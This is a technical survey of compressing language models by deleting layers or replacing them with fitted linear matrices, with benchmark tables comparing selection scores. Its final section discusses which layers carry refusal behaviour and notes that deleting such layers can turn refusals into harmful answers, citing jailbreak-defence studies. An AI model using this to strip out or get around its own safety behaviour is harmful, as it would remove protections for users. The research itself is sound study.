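The bound favours layer B over layer A, although a matrix leaves twenty times as much of layer B's variance unexplained. Layer A scores badly because of a component that makes up 1% of its output. In a wide model, the sum in the bound roughly counts the output directions that the input doesn't predict, no matter how little the layer writes into each.

The variance of real attention outputs is spread very unevenly across directions. In Qwen3-8B-Base, Dhor and Chen found about 9% of the variance in the strongest of 4,096 directions, compared with the 0.02% it would have if all were equal. The canonical components don't have to line up with those directions, so this finding doesn't determine the weights, but it makes equal weights unlikely.

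### Why not rank by the exact error?

The exact error is easier to compute than the bound. Once the engineer has the surrogate's matrix W, it is

1 − trace(W · Cov(x, y)) / trace(Cov(y, y))

which needs no canonical correlations at all. A bound is useful when the true quantity is unknown or expensive to compute, and here it is neither. The theorem doesn't extend to new text either, since the correlations describe the same calibration data as the exact error.

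One could still argue for using the sum because it gives every component the same weight, which is a defensible guess for someone who doesn't know which components later layers use. Later layers might depend heavily on the component that makes up 1% of layer A's output. A surrogate for layer A would lose that component entirely, but this would add little to the exact error.

*PCC* provides some evidence that variance matters. In Llama 2 7B, the 20 coordinates that changed most across a run of seven blocks had an average variance 37 times the overall average, which works out to about 18% of the total variance. Correcting only the top 0.5% of coordinates after deleting a run of blocks improved perplexity by an average of 41% across four models. These results concern whole blocks, but they suggest that ranking components without regard to their size discards useful information.

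However, a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a good model. *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (2026) compared ways of reducing the rank of the final matrix in each attention block of Pythia 1.4B. The method with the lowest reconstruction error had the second-worst perplexity among those that left the model coherent. Neither the sum nor the exact error accounts for how later layers change a mistake. A direct test of the two rankings would replace the layers chosen using each one and compare the resulting losses, but Erdogan and colleagues' published test compares the bound with cosine distance.

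### Results for attention

Erdogan and colleagues measured average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. They compared their surrogates with an earlier method that deletes the attention parts whose input and output have the smallest cosine distance. Three of the models have 32 attention parts, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama has 80.

| Model | Parts removed | Deletion | Linear surrogates |
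|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (full model 70.1) | 8 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| | 12 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| | 16 | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (full model 70.1) | 8 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| | 12 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| | 16 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (full model 63.6) | 8 | 63.5 | 63.2 |
| | 12 | 60.7 | 62.4 |
| | 16 | 50.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reduced precision (full model 76.0) | 32 | 75.7 | 76.0 |
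| | 48 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| | 54 | 48.3 | 65.4 |

Each average for the smaller models has a standard error of about 0.4, so with eight attention parts removed there is no clear difference between replacing them and deleting them. A quarter of the attention parts seem to contribute almost nothing to these benchmarks, so replacing them without losing accuracy is not evidence that they are linear. Replacement does better than deletion once twelve or more parts are removed. The gap is largest in the 70-billion-parameter model, where deleting 54 of the 80 parts lowers the score by nearly 28 points and replacing them lowers it by less than 11.

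Random guessing would score about 34 on this set of benchmarks, so Mistral's drop to 58.8 with half its attention replaced is bigger than it appears. The drop also varies widely between tasks. Erdogan and colleagues give the individual scores for a version that chose its layers by cosine distance and reached the same average of 58.8. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge with four options per question, its accuracy was 33.0, compared with 62.4 when only four parts were replaced and 25 expected from guessing. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, accuracy fell only from 74.0 to 70.2, so an engineer who looked at that test alone would conclude that half the model's attention was dispensable.

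Tests that require the model to write can reveal damage sooner. Given a word problem about the number of flowers in a garden, Llama 3 8B Instruct reasoned correctly with 12 surrogates but produced repetitive nonsense with 16. When parts were deleted instead, it answered correctly after losing eight, miscounted after 12, and produced sentence fragments after 16. This is a single illustrative problem, but it shows a failure that a multiple-choice score can miss.

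The gain in speed is moderate. Replacing 12 attention parts made Mistral generate text 27% faster, and deleting them made it 29% faster, since deletion leaves no matrix to multiply by. The DeepSeek model became 32% faster with 12 linear replacements. Its accuracy loss is below 1% according to the paper's abstract, but 1.2 points in the detailed results.

Erdogan and colleagues got poor results when they used the same procedure on whole blocks. A block's surrogate must replace the MLP as well as attention, so this result is consistent with Yom Din and colleagues' finding that linear approximation does less harm to attention than to the MLP.

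Further training of the surrogates helped little. Erdogan and colleagues trained low-rank corrections to the surrogate matrices in the DeepSeek model on 5,000 samples of web text. Accuracy rose from 62.4 to 62.5 with 12 parts replaced, and from 56.8 to 58.2 with 16, well below the full model's 63.6. Part of the remaining loss is probably due to the matrices' inability to bring in information from other tokens. A longer training run with larger corrections might recover more.

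### How much the ranking contributes

The two methods in the comparison with deletion differ both in which layers they choose and in how they treat those layers. Erdogan and colleagues' test with cosine distance can separate the effects of these differences, because it uses linear surrogates but chooses the layers by the same criterion as the deletion method.

| Model and parts removed | Deletion, cosine ranking | Surrogates, cosine ranking | Surrogates, bound ranking |
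|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 12 | 66.5 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| Mistral 7B, 16 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 | 55.2 | 58.0 | 62.5 |

In Mistral, nearly all the benefit comes from the matrices. Changing the ranking adds 0.6 points when 12 attention parts are replaced, barely more than the standard error. It adds nothing at 16, where the averages are identical, which suggests that both criteria selected the same half of the attention parts. In Llama, the matrices add 2.8 points and changing the ranking adds another 4.5. Erdogan and colleagues conclude that the bound is more stable than cosine distance when many layers are replaced. The Llama result supports this conclusion, but it comes from one setting in one model.

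Cosine distance is also a weak baseline for choosing which layers to replace, because it measures how far a layer turns the residual stream, not whether a matrix could reproduce the turn. A layer that rotated every vector by 90 degrees would have a large cosine distance, yet a matrix could replace it perfectly. Both the bound and the exact error would be zero for that layer.

### Dependence on the calibration text

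The calibration text matters more for surrogates than for deletion. Erdogan and colleagues removed eight attention parts and measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles and on C4, a large collection of web pages. They calibrated each method once on text from the test's source and once on text from the other.

| Model and test text | Deletion, same source | Deletion, other source | Surrogates, same source | Surrogates, other source |
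|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wikipedia | 7.39 | 7.48 | 7.18 | 9.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, C4 | 11.35 | 11.40 | 11.37 | 12.22 |
| Mistral 7B, Wikipedia | 6.81 | 6.81 | 5.59 | 7.33 |
| Mistral 7B, C4 | 9.20 | 9.20 | 9.08 | 9.85 |

In all four cases where the sources differ, replacing the attention part with a surrogate matrix does more harm than deleting it. Yom Din and colleagues found that their matrices transferred well between Wikipedia and news, but they measured agreement on the top prediction, which is less sensitive than perplexity. Web pages and encyclopedia articles are much more similar to each other than to attempts to trick a chatbot.

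Deletion uses the calibration text only to choose layers, so comparing its results across calibration texts shows how stable that choice is. Mistral's perplexities are identical for both texts, which suggests that cosine distance selected the same eight attention parts each time. Llama's differ slightly, so at least one selected part must differ. The surrogates' results don't show how stable the bound's choice is, because a different calibration text changes the matrices as well as the ranking.

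### Selection rules since 2025

Later methods have kept the fitted matrices but moved away from canonical correlations. Cunegatti, Vukojevic and colleagues (2026), in *From Layers to Submodules*, choose attention parts and MLPs separately, anywhere in the network, and fit a low-rank linear surrogate to each. If h is the stream and δ the update that an attention part adds to it, they score the part by

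impact = (1 − cos(h, h + δ)) · ‖δ‖ / ‖h‖

and replace the parts with the lowest impact. An update of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 10 scores about 0.0005. An update that merely doubles the stream's length scores zero, because the direction doesn't change. That would be a serious flaw in a rule for deletion, but a linear surrogate can restore the missing length.

The impact score measures how much an update changes the stream, and canonical correlations measure how well a matrix can predict the output. The damage from replacing a layer depends on both. A large update is safe to replace if a matrix predicts it well, and even an update that a matrix predicts poorly may be safe to lose if it is small.

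Cunegatti and colleagues do combine the two for the MLPs of base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. Their score includes the fitted surrogate's error, and it gave lower perplexity than cosine distance. In instruction-tuned models, however, cosine distance gave higher accuracy, which they attribute to the size of MLP updates becoming a noisy signal after instruction training. They score the MLPs only after replacing the attention parts, so that the ranking reflects the stream the MLPs will receive.

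At 25% compression, their method kept 84.6% of the original accuracy and multiplied perplexity by 2.42. The best figures among four competing methods, two of them versions of ReplaceMe, were 81.6% and 4.34. The comparison did not include Neural Block Linearization, so it doesn't show whether the impact score chooses attention parts better than the bound does.

A ranking computed once on the intact model also doesn't account for how replacing one layer affects the others. *Distill-then-Replace* (2026) replaced attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B with linear attention, which needs less computation but still combines information from several tokens. It found that replacing one layer changes the role of others. For example, two attention parts might carry the same information, so that either could be replaced if the other remained, but scoring them separately would suggest replacing both. The paper therefore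 uses results on validation data to guide the selection.

*NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation* (2026) restricts one layer at a time to a window of recent tokens, measures how much the loss rises, and keeps full attention in the nine layers where it rises most. These were layers 1, 3, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 21 and 34, so the need for distant tokens didn't follow a simple trend with depth. Accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 54.2% when the full-attention layers were evenly spaced. Using 16 calibration examples instead of 64 changed two of the nine layers and lowered accuracy to 62.2%.

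## The view that replaceability has to be measured layer by layer

Researchers who take this view delete or damage layers and measure the effect on the model. They don't expect a formula to predict which layers a model can lose, and they treat every score computed from activations as a guess until a measurement confirms it. Most of their experiments delete layers, which usually does more harm than replacing each one with a fitted matrix.

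### Deleting the layers that change the stream least

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced a score that many later studies use as a baseline. If x is the residual stream as it enters a block and x′ the stream as it leaves, then

Block Influence = 1 − average of (x · x′) / (‖x‖ · ‖x′‖)

A block that leaves the direction of the stream unchanged scores zero. Men and colleagues ran a sample of books through each model and deleted the blocks with the lowest scores. In Llama 2 7B, deleting nine of the 32 blocks lowered the average score on 13 benchmarks from 47.8 to 41.2, so the model kept 86% of it. That percentage slightly overstates how much ability the model kept, because the full model already performed at chance level on two of the tests and so had no ability to lose on them.

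The average also combines very different results. The score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, while the score on XSum, a summarisation test, fell from 19.4 to 0.67. In a reduced-precision copy of the model, deleting nine blocks raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, but MMLU accuracy did not fall. Men and colleagues acknowledge that deletion hurts text generation more than multiple-choice answers. The XSum score of the larger Llama 2 13B fell much less, from 23.5 to 17.6, after a quarter of its blocks were deleted.

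Later blocks tend to have the lowest scores. Men and colleagues explain this by the growing length of the stream, which has little to do with what those blocks compute. In a newly initialised transformer, the stream grows longer from block to block while each update stays about the same size, so a late block can score far lower than an early one that makes an equally large update. For example, an update of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 10 gives a Block Influence of 0.005, while the same update to a stream of length 30 gives 0.0006.

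The last block is an exception. Deleting it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Nearly all of the increase came from the MLP, since deleting the attention part alone raised it only to 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that the last MLP is part of the step that turns the residual stream into word predictions.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted the run of consecutive blocks that changed the direction of the residual stream least, then repaired some of the damage with brief fine-tuning on web text. As they deleted more blocks, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat and then fell suddenly to chance. The drop came at 45% to 55% of the blocks in the Llama 2 family (close to half of the 80 blocks in Llama 2 70B), 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen family.

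Gromov and colleagues found no such threshold in the loss. After fine-tuning, the loss on web text rose slowly and steadily with every deletion, including at the points where MMLU accuracy collapsed. They also report that any amount of deletion lowered scores on two other tests, GSM8K (multi-step school maths problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). They infer that the early layers probably store knowledge and the deep layers matter for computations such as mathematical reasoning.

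A third study from 2024, *What Matters in Transformers* by He and colleagues, applied the same kind of cosine score across several datasets. According to *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026), He and colleagues concluded that the same layers are unimportant whatever the task. In Erdogan and colleagues' comparison, deleting a quarter of Mistral 7B's attention parts did little damage, but deleting half did a lot.

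The effect of skipping attention also depends on the task. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) tested several models with attention skipped in their top layers. The models often still performed well at naming capitals, answering questions about a passage and processing news articles, but all of them fell to chance level on maths exercises.

### Why a small change to the stream can matter

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a low cosine score does not guarantee that a layer can be deleted safely. For any set of labelled examples without duplicates, and any score above zero, however small, they construct a transformer that classifies every example correctly. One of its middle layers has exactly that score, the lowest in the network, and deleting that layer makes every answer wrong.

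The construction relies on later layers to enlarge a small change. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a block adds 0.1 to a coordinate that was zero. The cosine distance between the block's input and output is only 0.00005. If a later block multiplies this coordinate by 1,000, it becomes 100 and dominates the stream. The other layers must also make large changes to coordinates that don't affect the final prediction, so that those layers score high without contributing anything.

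The theorem shows that such a network can exist, but not that training produces one. Hinostroza and colleagues tested trained models by deleting one block at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and measuring accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two blocks, which are obviously important. Among the 28 middle blocks, the correlation between the cosine score and the loss of accuracy was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Block 16 of OLMo has a low score, but deleting it reduced accuracy by an average of 66%.

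They also report that the score gave a block the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure overstates the score's weakness, because a random order of 28 blocks would be wrong 96.4% of the time and even a good ranking would seldom be exactly right. Their count of large errors, 53.6% of cases, is more informative.

Hinostroza and colleagues propose measuring the loss of accuracy directly:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

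A layer scores zero if deleting it changes nothing and one if deleting it reduces the model to guessing. By this measure, He and colleagues were wrong to conclude that the task hardly matters. Deleting block 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of maths instructions and about 1% on a set of coding instructions. Deleting block 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on the maths set and lowered it by about 6% on the coding set.

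Hinostroza and colleagues ranked the blocks of Llama 3 8B by directly measuring each block's effect on HellaSwag's training questions. With this ranking, they could delete 22% of the blocks and keep accuracy above 75%. Some of the damage that Gromov and colleagues saw on HellaSwag therefore came from deleting the wrong blocks.

### Proved bounds for single matrices

The main bound that Basu and colleagues use concerns an engineer who removes some of the entries of a weight matrix. If R is the matrix of the removed entries, the output for an input x changes by at most

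‖R‖ · ‖x‖

where ‖R‖ is the largest factor by which R can stretch any vector. This holds for every input and any architecture, because it concerns only a multiplication. Basu and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. They then compared the bound with the actual error more than 4.6 million times in three models and found no violations. As they say themselves, this tests the code and not the theorem.

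To get from single matrices to a whole network, they need to know what later layers do to an error. Suppose that layer i introduces an error of size εᵢ, and that it enlarges any error already in the stream by a factor of at most Kᵢ. The error after layer i is then at most Kᵢ times the error before it, plus εᵢ. Applying this rule to one layer after another gives

total error ≤ sum over i of εᵢ · (product of Kⱼ over all later layers j)

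If three layers each introduce an error of 0.1, and the second and third can enlarge earlier errors by factors of 1.5 and 1.2, the total error is at most 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.1 = 0.4. The first layer's error contributes most because both later layers enlarge it. The formula resembles Sakamoto and Sato's bound for state-space models, which also gives early layers the most weight.

The formula is a guarantee only if each K really is the largest factor by which the layer can enlarge an error. Basu and colleagues instead measure how much longer the stream becomes:

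K = ‖stream after the layer‖ / ‖stream before the layer‖

These two quantities can be very different. Suppose the stream is a single number and a layer turns x into 20x − 190. An input of 10 gives an output of 10, so the measured K is 1. If an earlier compressed layer outputs 10.1 instead of 10, the output is 12, so an error of 0.1 has become an error of 2.

Basu and colleagues point out this problem and call the result a diagnostic. The product of the measured ratios over all layers averaged 56 in Qwen3.5-2B, 102 in GPT-2 Small and 259 in Mistral 7B, and never exceeded 528. True worst-case factors would make the formula useless, because Basu and colleagues measured sensitivities of about 300 to 13,000 for the attention and MLP parts, and twelve factors of 300 multiply to about 5 × 10²⁹.

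Basu and colleagues used a computer to check only the two-layer case of this step, as the inequality ε₁K + ε₂ ≤ (ε₁ + ε₂)K for K ≥ 1. This inequality is simple arithmetic and doesn't establish how errors pass through a transformer layer. An auditor can therefore rely on the bound for each matrix but not on the total for the network.

### The contraction factor

Basu and colleagues get a more useful picture by measuring the errors themselves. They add a small disturbance to the vectors that enter the first block and compare the disturbed stream with the original one after every layer. If h is the original stream and e the difference between the two, the relative squared error is

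V = ‖e‖² / ‖h‖²

The contraction factor ρ of a layer is V after the layer divided by V before it. The error shrinks relative to the stream when ρ is below one and grows when it is above one. Relative error is a sensible measure because normalisation rescales the stream before each attention part and MLP.

It might seem that a layer with a low factor corrects errors, but most layers with low factors don't. The contraction factor can be split into two growth rates:

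ρ = (growth of the error)² / (growth of the stream)²

In the first block of GPT-2 Small, ρ is about 0.25. The stream becomes about 11 times as long there, so its squared length grows by a factor of 123. The squared error must then grow by a factor of about 0.25 × 123, or 31, so the error itself becomes more than five times as large and shrinks only relative to the stream. Basu and colleagues conclude that contraction comes mainly from the residual connections, which let the stream grow faster than the error.

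An error that starts inside the first block is not diluted in this way, which Basu and colleagues give as one reason why damage to that block harms GPT-2 Small so much. Heavily compressing a single matrix, the first one in the first block's MLP, raised perplexity from 23 to about 460,000. The same compression from the fourth block on raised it by less than 4.

Contraction does not explain which models tolerate compression. The table compares the factors with the result of setting half of all weights to zero.

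| Model | Steps between layers with ρ below 1 | Largest ρ | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 11 | 0.96 | 120 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 of 23 | 2.05 | 122 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 13 of 23 | 1.11 | 3 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 19 of 29 | 1.12 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 of 31 | 1.14 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 35 | 1.33 | 42,922 |

GPT-2 Small shrinks errors at every step and still does far worse than three models that amplify them at many steps. Basu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the greater redundancy of wider models, but Mistral and Qwen3-8B have the same width and opposite results. The measurements are also noisy, with the largest factor varying between 1.1 and 1.7 from run to run.

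Within GPT-2 Small, the factors are more informative. Basu and colleagues compressed one component at a time and measured how far the model's internal representations drifted. The drift correlated at 0.44 with the product of all later layers' factors, and hardly at all with the compressed layer's own factor. The layers after an error thus seem to matter more than the layer where it starts, as the composition formula suggests.

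### How well the scores predict the damage

Basu and colleagues also use the contraction factor ρ to choose which layers to delete. They rank layers by |ρ − 1| and delete those with factors closest to one first, reasoning that such a layer neither amplifies nor dampens errors and so may be doing little. This doesn't necessarily follow. A layer that rotated every vector by 90 degrees would preserve every relative error and have a factor of exactly one, but deleting it would give the later layers very different inputs.

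To test the score, they deleted 31 layers of Llama 2 7B one at a time. The intact model had a perplexity of 5.5, and 21 of the deletions raised it by less than 0.5. Deleting layer 12 did the least damage, raising perplexity by 0.22, a factor of 1.04. Deleting either of the first two layers did by far the most damage, and deleting the first raised perplexity by a factor of 9.4. Across all the layers tested, the rank correlation between |ρ − 1| and the damage was 0.46. This is better than chance but accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks.

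In Mistral 7B, the same correlation was 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the update relative to the stream had a stronger correlation there, at 0.48. Block Influence did not significantly predict the damage from single deletions in either model.

Deleting any one of the 21 layers alone raises perplexity only slightly, but each deletion makes deleting the remaining layers more harmful. If the individual increases simply added up, deleting eight of these layers would raise perplexity by less than 4. The best set of eight that Basu and colleagues report raises it by 6.1, and no other set does better if their search was as exhaustive as they say.

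Ranking layers by Block Influence and ranking them by contraction factor select completely different layers to delete. The last column of the table gives average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Layers deleted from Llama 2 7B | Chosen by | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.5 | 72.3% |
| 24, 26, 27, 28 | Block Influence | 8.8 | 68.2% |
| 10, 12, 13, 30 | contraction factor | 8.6 | 65.1% |
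| 21, 23 to 29 | Block Influence | 25.3 | 59.9% |
| 7, 9 to 14, 30 | contraction factor | 16.2 | 58.3% |
| 10 to 14, 24, 26, 30 | equal blend of the two | 14.2 | 60.0% |

The two sets of eight layers do not overlap. The contraction factor gives better perplexity but worse accuracy, so the better choice depends on the test. With 300 questions per benchmark, the accuracy difference at eight layers could be noise, but the three-point difference at four layers is less likely to be. The blend looks best at eight layers, but Basu and colleagues tried five weightings of the two scores and judged them on the same tests, which tends to make the best one look better than it is.

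The order changes again in other models. Deleting four layers from Mistral 7B gave a perplexity of 8.2 with Block Influence and 9.0 with the contraction factor, and Block Influence also gave better accuracy. In Qwen3.5-2B, the contraction factor gave a lower perplexity than Block Influence, 33.4 compared with 46.2. The simplest rule, deleting four layers from the end, gave perplexities of 9.7 in Llama 2 7B, 62 in Mistral 7B and 2,467 in Qwen3.5-2B.

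### Damage that perplexity and multiple-choice tests miss

Critics of layer deletion say the usual tests are too easy. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. To solve a maths problem or write a program, it has to produce hundreds or thousands of tokens, and one error can make the result wrong.

A small loss of reliability adds up over many steps. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects an error, it completes 100 steps without error about 90% of the time. At 99% per step, that falls to about 37%. Real models sometimes correct their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. But a difference of 0.9 percentage points per step would hardly show in a multiple-choice score.

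In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted single layers from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They tested each altered model on GSM8K (maths), HumanEval+ (writing short programs) and XSum (summarisation). Deleting some layers made little difference, including early ones in Qwen and deep ones in Llama. Deleting others sharply reduced performance in maths or coding, and the positions of these layers differed from model to model. Deleting a single layer affected summarisation much less.

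Errors accumulating over a long answer explain only part of this. In one example, an altered model set up a word problem correctly and then multiplied 32 by 6 to get 364. Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic separately, using 200 questions with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" Deleting some middle layers of Llama greatly reduced accuracy, even though the model had to produce only one token. In the coding tests, deleting layer 23 of Qwen led to many unmatched parentheses. Each of these skills seems to depend on a few particular layers, at least in these models.

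The results also conflict with Gromov and colleagues' idea that deep layers do the mathematics, because the arithmetic failures in Llama came from middle layers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that deleting early or middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test, by up to six percentage points. The damage was less widespread on HellaSwag.

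In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Such models usually do better when allowed to write more, an effect known as test-time scaling. Wang and colleagues removed one to three layers from Qwen3-8B (36 layers) and s1.1-7B (28 layers). They either deleted layers by Block Influence, deleted them from the end while keeping the last layer, or merged neighbouring layers. They then tested the models on competition maths and graduate-level science questions, letting them reason for 512 to 8,192 tokens.

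On AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems, raising the token limit from 512 to 8,192 increased Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 35% to 45% with one layer removed, but only from 8% to 15% with two removed, averaged over the three methods. When Wang and colleagues deleted layers by Block Influence, accuracy on AIME24 was near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone, while MMLU accuracy declined gradually. Removing a single layer severely reduced the performance of the smaller s1.1-7B, and with two layers removed, more reasoning did not improve it.

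Many of the failed answers repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least ten times. Deleting one layer chosen by Block Influence raised Qwen3-8B's share of looping answers from 10% to 40%, and deleting two raised it to 100%. Penalising repetition during generation didn't help. With one layer deleted, a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 48% to 12%, though a penalty that strong might also harm an intact model.

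Wang and colleagues also deleted each layer of both models, one at a time, and report that almost all of them contribute to reasoning on AIME24. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by more than three percentage points. The test can therefore show large losses but can't rank layers with similar effects.

### How much retraining recovers

Fine-tuning after deletion restores multiple-choice accuracy much better than it restores reasoning. Shrestha and colleagues deleted a quarter of the layers and trained each altered model on answers written by the intact model. When they chose the layers by Block Influence, Llama 3.1 8B recovered to 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but only to 63% on tests that require it to write. Mistral 7B recovered to 82% and 42% respectively. Its summarisation score stayed below a tenth of the original, so although summarisation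 is robust to single deletions, it is not robust to the loss of eight layers.

They then made the task as easy as they could by retraining all the remaining weights on nearly 54,000 solutions to GSM8K's training problems and testing the models on other problems from the same set.

| Model | Layers deleted | Intact model | After deletion | Best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 of 28 | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
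| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 32 | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 8 of 32 | 46.1% | not given | 11.3% |

The retraining recovered well over half of the lost accuracy in Qwen and Llama, so the models could still relearn much of the skill after the deletions. More training might recover more. To look for evidence, Shrestha and colleagues turned to a public model whose developers had deleted half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and trained the rest on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it solved 24% of the GSM8K problems, about half as many as the original model. This is weak evidence about the limits of recovery, because the developers report better results after additional training stages and other details of the model's training also differ.

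Fine-tuning can also remove the visible symptoms without restoring the ability. When Wang and colleagues trained their altered models on worked solutions, looping answers almost disappeared. Accuracy improved substantially in Qwen3-8B with two or three layers missing, but the altered model still fell further behind the intact one as both reasoned for longer. Someone who checked only whether the answers looked fluent would have thought the repair had worked.

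All these results come from deleting or merging layers, so they don't show how much of the damage a linear surrogate would prevent. Men and colleagues did try replacing the deleted layers in Llama 2 7B with small trained MLPs, which are more flexible than a matrix. The XSum score rose from 0.67 to 4.9, still far below the original model's 19.4.

### Which results carry over from one model to another

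The most consistent finding is that removing the first layers badly hurts performance. This happens in GPT-2, Llama 2 and the mainly Chinese-language Baichuan 2, and Shrestha and colleagues left the first layer out of most of their charts because deleting it gave such poor results. Gromov and colleagues' explanation is that deleting an early layer changes the input to every layer after it, while deleting a late one affects only the few that remain.

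Models differ more in how far this sensitive region extends. It covers the first three blocks in GPT-2 Small, but Qwen2.5 7B can lose some of its early layers with little damage. The first block's sensitivity also varies. Basu and colleagues removed more and more of its weights until perplexity rose by 100 points. GPT-2 Small reached that point soon after losing half of the block's weights, and Mistral 7B only after losing 95%.

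A layer can be nearly linear even when deleting it badly damages the model. In GPT-2 Small, heavily compressing one matrix in the first MLP ruined the model, but replacing that whole MLP with Whipp's fitted matrix did little harm. The model depends heavily on what the first MLP computes, and a matrix can compute most of it. Someone relying on deletion experiments alone would have ranked this layer among the last to try replacing.

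There is no similar agreement about which middle and late layers matter least. In Llama 2 7B, the contraction factor identifies layers 7 to 14, while Block Influence identifies layers 21 to 29. In Mistral 7B, the most removable layers are 23 to 27. OLMo depends heavily on layers 8 and 16, in a region where other models can lose layers with little damage. Deleting the last layer does a lot of damage in most models. Gromov and colleagues found that deleting the layers just before it usually does little, but deleting layers from the end gave the very poor results in Qwen3.5-2B.

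The calibration text can change the ranking even within one model. When Wang and colleagues computed Block Influence for Qwen3-8B, the layers ranked least important were 20, 17 and 21 on books, but 2, 3 and 1 on maths problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the order hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that models specialised in reasoning are more sensitive to the choice of text.

Direct measurement avoids some of these problems, but it takes many more runs and its results are also specific to the test. Choosing the best seven of 28 layers by trying every combination would take about 1.2 million tests. Shrestha and colleagues instead used a greedy search, which takes 175 tests. It deletes the layer whose removal does the least damage, tests all the remaining layers again, and repeats. After fine-tuning, the greedy choice left Qwen2.5 7B with 53% of its original score on the writing tests, compared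 with 47% for Block Influence. It did worse than Block Influence in Llama 3.1 8B (54% compared with 63%) and Mistral 7B (29% compared with 42%). The search had measured the damage before fine-tuning, and the layers whose removal did the least damage then were not always the ones whose loss the model could best make up for during fine-tuning.

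## Whether safety behaviour sits in the layers that are hard to compress

The hypothesis is that layers an engineer can simplify without loss do nothing important for safety. If that were true, auditors could use compressibility to decide which layers to examine.

The hypothesis is that safety behaviour depends on a small part of the model, that this part lies in layers that are hard to compress, and that it can be found using compressibility scores such as Block Influence. There is good evidence that refusal depends more on some weights than on others, although studies differ on which layers contain those weights. The evidence that those layers are the hard ones to compress is weak, and the best-controlled experiment suggests the opposite. No one seems to have compared a layer's compressibility score with its effect on safety.

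Whether the hypothesis holds also depends on whether "simplify" means replacing a layer or deleting it. Suppose a layer only doubles the part of the residual stream that leads the model to refuse. A matrix can do this exactly, so replacing the layer with a fixed linear surrogate doesn't change the model's output. Deleting the layer halves that signal and may turn refusals into harmful answers. A layer can therefore be linear and still essential to safety. At most, the hypothesis could hold for layers that an engineer can delete, and only if a layer that is unnecessary for ordinary text is also unnecessary for refusal.

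### The 2024 work on "safety layers"

The best case for the hypothesis combines deletion experiments with early attempts to locate refusal. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) removed runs of consecutive layers from four models and tested whether each shortened model still refused 100 harmful requests. They defined the safety layers as those most often missing when a model gave a harmful answer. They found that most of these were early in the network, and concluded that almost none of the later layers took part in the defence.

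Early layers are also generally the hardest to delete, and later layers tend to have the lowest Block Influence scores. If later layers play no role in refusal, deleting the lowest-scoring layers should leave refusal intact.

However, deleting an early layer also disturbs the later ones, so it can weaken refusal even if later layers produce it. Zhao and colleagues stopped deleting more layers once the answers became nonsensical, which rules out complete breakdown but not milder general damage. They also studied jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When they translated the stream at each layer into word predictions, several late layers strongly favoured the harmful answer, while some other layers still gave refusal words a fairly high probability. The model's intermediate predictions can therefore still switch between refusal and compliance long after the early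 layers.

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, also from 2024, instead placed the safety layers in a short run of middle layers, which it found crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. Keeping these layers fixed during later fine-tuning preserved much of the model's security.

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found a similar pattern by comparing the vectors for different requests at every layer. It measured the cosine similarity between two normal requests, and between a normal and a malicious one. The two similarities were close in the lower layers, separated quickly in the middle layers and then stayed a stable distance apart. This shows where the two kinds of request begin to differ in the residual stream, but not which layers turn that difference into a refusal. The stream carries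 information forward, so the gap could persist even if no later layer used it.

### How localised refusal is

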